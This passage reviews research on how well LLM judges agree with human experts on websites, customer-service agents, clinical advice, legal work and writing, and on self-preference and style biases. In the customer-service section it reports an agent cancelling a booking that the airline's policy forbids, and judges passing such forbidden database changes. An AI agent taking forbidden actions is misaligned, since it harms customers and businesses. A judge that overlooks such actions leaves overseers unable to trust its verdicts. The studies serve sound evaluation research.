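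The gap also depends on the rubric. When two experts compared 100 pairs of websites without one, they agreed on only 65%, less often than GPT-4.1 matched the final verdicts. With a rubric, experts agreed on 92% of 50 pairs. Most of the change came from ties. Excluding them, experts agreed on 91% of pairs without the rubric and 96% with it. Ties make up 17% of the final verdicts, so a judge that never declared a tie couldn't score above 83%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different ideas about when two websites are equally good.

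However, giving the judges a rubric hardly helped them compare pairs, probably because people could open a site and test each rubric item, while the judges had to infer from the code whether it would work.

Li and colleagues therefore built a judge that could test websites. One model planned the tests, an agent (UI-TARS-1.5) carried them out by operating the site, and another model summed up the results. This system agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, about the same as GPT-4.1 (60.9%) when it used the code and a screenshot to score each site separately.

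To find out why testing didn't help, the researchers gave both kinds of judge 502 individual tasks and asked whether the website could perform each one.

| Judge | Tasks it approved that really worked | Working tasks it approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the site | 82% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72% | 90% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 often approved code that looked right but didn't work. The agent could click through the site, so it made fewer of these mistakes. But it rejected 30% of the working features, sometimes because it got lost or misread what had happened. Agents have become much better at using software since 2025, so a current one might close part of the gap.

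Better navigation wouldn't fix every error, because judges also read requirements too literally. One rubric asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration". The website called the same feature "Presentation", and the instructions said to accept equivalents. A person accepted it, but both kinds of judge rejected it.

### Customer service

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies a case where a program can check the outcome exactly. In tau2-bench, an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and can change bookings and orders in a database. The agent passes if it takes any required actions and leaves the database in the correct state. Companies that use such agents have no list of correct outcomes, so they often have an LLM judge read the conversation instead.

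Im compared these two methods on 2,160 conversations. GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation and the agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had succeeded.

| | Benchmark passed | Benchmark failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge failed | 17 | 78 |

The two agreed on 56.2% of conversations, with a kappa of only 0.07. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 53.4%. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, so its errors weren't random. In one conversation, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent cancelled anyway. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

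A benchmark can define success too narrowly, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations themselves. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of cases (kappa 0.69). When the results are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark matched their final labels 82% of the time and the judge matched them 58% of the time. The judge's agreement with those labels was about 26 points lower than the annotators' initial agreement with each other, although the 84% isn't weighted the same way and only one annotator was independent of the study's design.

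The judge was especially bad at noticing forbidden changes to the database. It passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators confirmed such a change. Im had shortened long conversations, but the judge still passed 10 of the 11 when it received the full text. The strongest judge in the study passed six.

A simple program with no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The test favored the program, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made an unexpected change, which is what the program looks for. But the program also matched the annotators 77% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, well ahead of the judge. It did better with one fact from each task's answer key than the judge did by reading the whole conversation without that fact.

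LLM judges can read conversations accurately when the text contains the answer. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 read transcripts of conversations between speech models and answered narrow questions, such as whether one speaker had granted the other's request. Its verdicts matched the majority of human experts 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time. By the same reasoning as for the scientific formulas, one expert would match a reliable majority about 87–94% of the time, so Opus was about as good as an expert. Opus is a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini, so the type of question can't explain the whole difference. But these transcripts showed whether a speaker had granted a request, while the airline conversation showed that the agent had cancelled a booking but not whether it was allowed to.

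### Clinical advice in Rwanda

Medical advice can be partly checked. A doctor can look up the correct dose of a drug, but not whether an answer suits a health worker in a village clinic. In *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, six clinicians and five LLM judges used 11 criteria to score answers written by people and AI models to real questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four criteria. Combining several judges into a panel raised that to five.

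The judges may still have been able to tell good answers from bad ones on the other criteria. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, and that alone can make a judge fail an equivalence test even if it ranks the answers correctly. The study also describes the expert clinicians' ratings as highly inconsistent, which makes them a less reliable standard for the judges to match.

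The judges did substantially worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, than in English. Translating a question makes the medical facts harder to check only for a judge that knows the language less well, so this is the clearest evidence that judges need to know the language well even when the facts can be checked.

### What does a judge need in order to check?

LLM judges did badly on websites and database changes, which can both be checked, so the explanation is wrong if "checkable" only means that someone could check the work. If it means that the judge itself could check the work, the explanation risks becoming circular, because we could say after any failure that the judge lacked something. Three of these studies took a better approach by identifying what the judge lacked, supplying it, and seeing whether agreement improved.

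| What the researchers added | Judge | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions the judge had failed | GPT-4o | Kappa | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| The airline's or shop's policy | GPT-4.1 mini | Agreement on correct handling | 58% | 62% |
| An agent that tests the website | GPT-4.1 | Agreement on the better site | 65% | 66% |

A reference answer gives the judge the conclusion, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. These judges gained little from the policy document and the website tests, which still left them to work out the conclusion. With the policy, GPT-4.1 mini still passed all 11 conversations with forbidden changes. The strongest judge in Im's study used the policy and caught all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

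This may reflect the judges more than the approach. GPT-5.4-mini had to work out for itself whether a scientific formula met each requirement, and it came fairly close to the experts. It could check many requirements by running a short calculation, such as one to confirm that a formula never gives a negative mass. But whether a customer qualifies for a refund can depend on several rules and on facts scattered through a conversation. Im's two annotators also found this hard. Even with the policy in front of them, their kappa on whether the agent had complied was only 0.31.

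Having the correct answer usually brings a capable judge close to expert level, but a judge can also come close without it. The *GDPval* grader was only five points behind experts on professional tasks, most of which have no single correct result.

When tasks have a right answer, a developer can estimate the risk of wrong verdicts in advance by asking the judge to do a sample of the tasks. Where the judge fails, its verdicts on other models' attempts are probably unreliable, and the developer needs a reference answer. A model can write that answer, which saves work, but a person still has to verify it.

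## Do judges reward different qualities from those experts value?

An LLM judge can have everything it needs to check a piece of work and still disagree with experts because it values different qualities. On this explanation, judges favour much the same qualities in every task, namely polish, length, explicit justification and similarity to their own text, so they agree with experts only where experts favour those qualities too. The results for literature reviews fit this explanation well, since Qwen3-235B marked the human drafts down on every quality.

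Controlled tests only partly support the idea that LLM judges reward different qualities from those experts value. Judges do seem to weigh some features differently from people, but much of their apparent bias towards their own writing comes from ordinary errors, and some disagreement comes from how they use a rating scale.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output higher than equally good output from other sources. This bias is easy to overestimate because a strong model's output may really be better. A judge also tends to grade badly on the questions it answers badly, so it may choose its own wrong answer even without self-preference.

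Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated confusion from favouritism by changing the author. They took questions on which the judge's response was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the judge still chose its own. Then they swapped in another model's response that was also worse than the competitor's, and subtracted:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse response) − P(judge chooses another model's worse response)

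The subtraction removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Judge | Chose its own worse response | Self-preference after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

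The smallest model chose its own response over a better one half the time, no better than chance, but it chose other models' worse responses just as often. The largest model made fewer mistakes, but more of them favoured its own responses. Unless the error rate on other models' responses is subtracted, a small model's poor grading looks like bias. This may explain why *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which supplied these responses and quality labels, reports less self-preference in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues report more.

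More self-preference remained on open-ended tasks, with about 1% left on maths problems, 21% on AlpacaEval and 32% on a test of truthfulness. This fits the idea that taste matters more when there is no right answer, although other language models supplied the quality labels for the open-ended tasks. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own worse summary less often than it chose other models' worse summaries, so judges don't always favour their own work.

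LLM judges can also favor their own output when a program can check every criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failing code at 1.8 times the rate for unrelated models' failing code, and GPT-5 did so at 20 times the rate.

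I doubt that all of this is favouritism.

GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, and it is least able to detect its own failures, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code will probably misread it again when grading. Pombal and colleagues report controlling for difficulty, but a problem can be easy for most models and still mislead GPT-5. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, which are hard to misread, no judge's ratio exceeded 1.5 and only two were clearly above 1.

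Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score on health conversations by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. The study compared judges with a majority vote of five LLM judges, so the result doesn't show how far each judge was from physicians.

### Is familiar text the cause?

One hypothesis is that judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, describes this as familiarity bias. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

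perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If a model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Language models learn from similar data, so one model's writing is often predictable to another. This familiarity could explain why LLM judges favour stories and literature reviews written by other models.

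Perplexity seems to explain only a small part of what judges reward. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9–16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. These results cover one judge and one kind of comparison, and a correlation can't show whether the judge favoured predictability itself or whether better answers were also more predictable.

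*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story ingredients from the same list. Each model picked 20 from 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, so each model had recognisable habits.

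Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but nearly every judge liked the selections of Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest advantage. After Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the average advantage was 0.003 points among the eight judges whose scores varied enough to be useful. These judges differed widely, with some still favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

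Telling a judge who had made the selection had a clearer effect. Judges gave an average score of about 4.9 when told a selection was their own and 4.5 when told another language model had made it, regardless of who really had. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Researchers can avoid this bias by hiding authorship, as many of the studies of fiction and scientific writing did, so it can't explain most of the gaps between judges and experts in those studies.

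Self-preference also can't explain why LLM judges and people disagree about human writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, people rated one teaching assistant's feedback much higher than another's, while the LLM judge rated the two about equally.

### Length, polish and mistakes

An early experiment, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), tested which qualities judges reward by planting flaws in answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying their length, factual errors and quality of English. The judges were GPT-4, Claude-1, 377 crowdworkers and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts. These 20 had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no particular expertise in the questions. The table gives an Elo rating for each type of answer, which starts at about 1000 and rises when that type wins comparisons.

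| Type of answer | "Experts" | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both models rated a longer answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, while the human graders rated them about equally. The models and the humans disagreed more about grammar. The human graders rated ungrammatical answers well above answers with major factual errors, and both models reversed that order. GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer even after identifying a factual error in it.

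The order of the ratings is more informative than their spread, because the human graders judged only 200 comparisons and an Elo rating needs many to move far from its starting point. Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and GPT-4's accuracy ratings became noticeably better. GPT-4 could evidently detect more errors than its overall verdict reflected.

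### A statistical model of the differences

Planted flaws show whether a judge reacts to a feature, but not which features matter in ordinary responses. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimated many differences at once with a model called Bridge. It works in four steps:

1. Each response, or pair of responses, has a hidden human score h. Cut-offs a₀, a₁ and so on turn h into a verdict, with P(verdict at or below level k) = 1 / (1 + exp(h − aₖ)).
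2. The judge has a hidden score j, which combines the human score with measured features of the response: j = βh + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … If γ₁ is zero, feature x₁ causes no systematic difference. If it is positive, the judge rewards that feature more than people do.
3. The researchers work out j from the probability of each verdict. They read these probabilities directly from the model or estimate them by asking it the same question 50 times. For a yes-or-no verdict, j is log(p / (1 − p)).
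4. They rearrange the equation to h = (j − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β and find the values that best predict the human verdicts.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and about 2,800 rated responses from BigGen Bench, a set of varied tasks with detailed rubrics. They started with 47 features, from word counts to an LLM's ratings of creativity, and merged those that overlapped. Three features had significant effects in the Chatbot Arena data.

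| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 | −1.61 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 | −1.10 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When one response is a standard deviation longer than the other, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it are about 0.58 times (exp(−0.54)) those of a judge that valued length as users did. Llama's figures are about three times GPT-4.1's in every row, but Llama isn't necessarily more biased, because the size of the figures depends on the scale of each judge's scores. The relative sizes of the figures for different features are similar across all six judges, as they would be if the judges shared the same tastes.

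The result for length contradicts the common view that judges overvalue long answers. It fits the data-analysis reports, where users favoured extra pages more than judges did. But Bridge could produce this result even if judges and users valued length equally, because step 2 has no term for a judge's random errors. Those errors make the judge's score an imperfect predictor of what users want, so the fitted model also uses length to improve its predictions. If users like longer responses, the judge then appears to undervalue length. The same problem affects creativity. It would produce the positive figure for bold text only if users disliked bold text, so that difference is more convincing.

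On BigGen Bench, creativity had no significant effect. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that people often use Chatbot Arena for play, while nobody had told the judges to value creativity. If so, the difference came from what the people wanted, as the rival explanation predicts. The researchers also found no significant differences on technical questions, though splitting the data made real differences harder to detect.

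Using 20 to 320 human labels to adjust only the cut-offs and scale of the judge's scores brought the largest improvement. This changes how confident the verdicts are and when the judge calls a tie or awards a 4 instead of a 5, but not which of two responses it scores higher. Adding the features improved the predictions a little more, with a clear gain in accuracy only on Chatbot Arena. Putting up to 80 worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o mini only slightly.

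### Do judges know more than they report?

A judge might detect a quality and still give a score that doesn't reflect it. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tests this by examining activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval news summaries and recorded thousands of activations just before each score.

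A second program, a sparse autoencoder, converted these numbers into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries experts had rated high or low. For fluency, this left 42 features for Gemma and 60 for Qwen. The researchers then used 1,280 summaries to fit a probe, a simple regression that predicts the experts' ratings from those features, and tested it on the other 320.

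Unlike the judge, the probe was trained on expert ratings, so the researchers also fitted a regression to the probabilities the judge gave to scores 1 to 5. The table shows agreement (alpha) with the experts' median rating for fluency.

| Prediction | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported score | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Judge's score probabilities, fitted to expert ratings | 0.38 | 0.39 |
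| Internal features, fitted to expert ratings | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Refitting the judge's own output accounts for 82% of Gemma's improvement and 71% of Qwen's, so most of the problem was how the judges used the scale. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%. One cause may be that the prompt told the judges to penalise formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case. Both judges' unrounded scores still had a positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings.

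The internal features added about 0.2 beyond that, so the activations contained some information that was missing from the scores. But the probe learned from the experts how to combine those features, and nobody tested whether the judge uses them when it produces a score. The result therefore doesn't prove that the experts' opinion was already represented in the judge and left out of its scores.

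The probe's predictions may also depend on which system wrote each summary, because the same 16 systems appear in the training and test data. Simple text properties, such as sentence length and punctuation, predicted the ratings very poorly, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A test on systems absent from the training data would be more convincing.

Gains were smaller on the other three qualities, and Gemma's reported scores for factual consistency were better than the probe's. A probe also cannot recover information that the judge never had, such as a paper missing from a literature review.

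### What do remedies reveal about the cause?

If an LLM judge disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, giving it the correct answer should help. If it uses the rating scale differently, refitting its scores to match the experts' scores should be enough. If it rewards the wrong qualities, it should improve after learning from experts' choices.

Changing the grading format tests whether the instructions are at fault. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each of 30 pieces of legal work, after prompts asking for excellent, good and intermediate quality. Fifty-one legal professionals, most of them practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, graded the versions. Each used an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared versions in pairs on others. The table gives average rank correlations.

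| Orders compared | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and intended quality | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 and intended quality | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 and lawyers | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and lawyers | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Even the lawyers barely recovered the intended order when they used rubrics, so an LLM judge's failure to recover it isn't evidence that the judge knows less law. Everyone did better with comparisons, which took the lawyers less than half as long. But the prompts may have given the "excellent" versions a recognisable style, which a reader could favour without checking the law. Real work is also often good in one respect and poor in another, and a rubric might handle that better than a comparison.

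The lawyers' 0.91 combines many people's comparisons. When Yang and colleagues split the lawyers by experience, these small groups scored between 0.22 and 0.74, a range that includes GPT-5.4's 0.42. Each correlation covers only three versions per task, so the averages are imprecise and GPT-5.4's improvement in agreement with lawyers could be due to chance.

The next table sets this beside other remedies. The measures differ, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable between rows.

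| Remedy | Work | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had failed | Kappa | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Refitting scores to expert ratings | Fluency of summaries, Gemma 3 | Alpha | −0.42 | 0.38 |
| Comparison instead of rubric | Legal work, GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Stronger judge | Usefulness of literature reviews | Rank correlation | 0.47 | 0.81 |
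| Training on human scores | Charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pearson's r | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Training on readers' votes | Stories, best untrained and trained models | Accuracy | 73% | 78% |

The results for charts and stories are the best evidence that judges give qualities the wrong weight. A small model is unlikely to learn much about visualisation from a couple of thousand scored charts, but it can learn how much weight people give to features it already detects. The labels came mostly from crowdworkers for the charts and from Reddit users for the stories, and the model learns their preferences, so neither result shows that training brings a judge closer to experts.

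LLM judges don't all seem to share the same taste. On the literature reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the human drafts higher than Qwen did, even though Claude had no training on expert verdicts. But greater ability doesn't reliably help, since newer judges match the human preferences in MT-Bench little better than older ones.

A developer with a few dozen expert ratings can first try refitting the judge's scores to them, since this takes the least work. If that fixes the disagreement, the judge was ordering the work correctly but using the scale differently. If the order is still wrong, the developer can give the judge a correct answer or the missing evidence on some of the disputed items. If the judge still scores the work experts reject higher, it is probably applying a different standard, and more information of the same kind is unlikely to change that.
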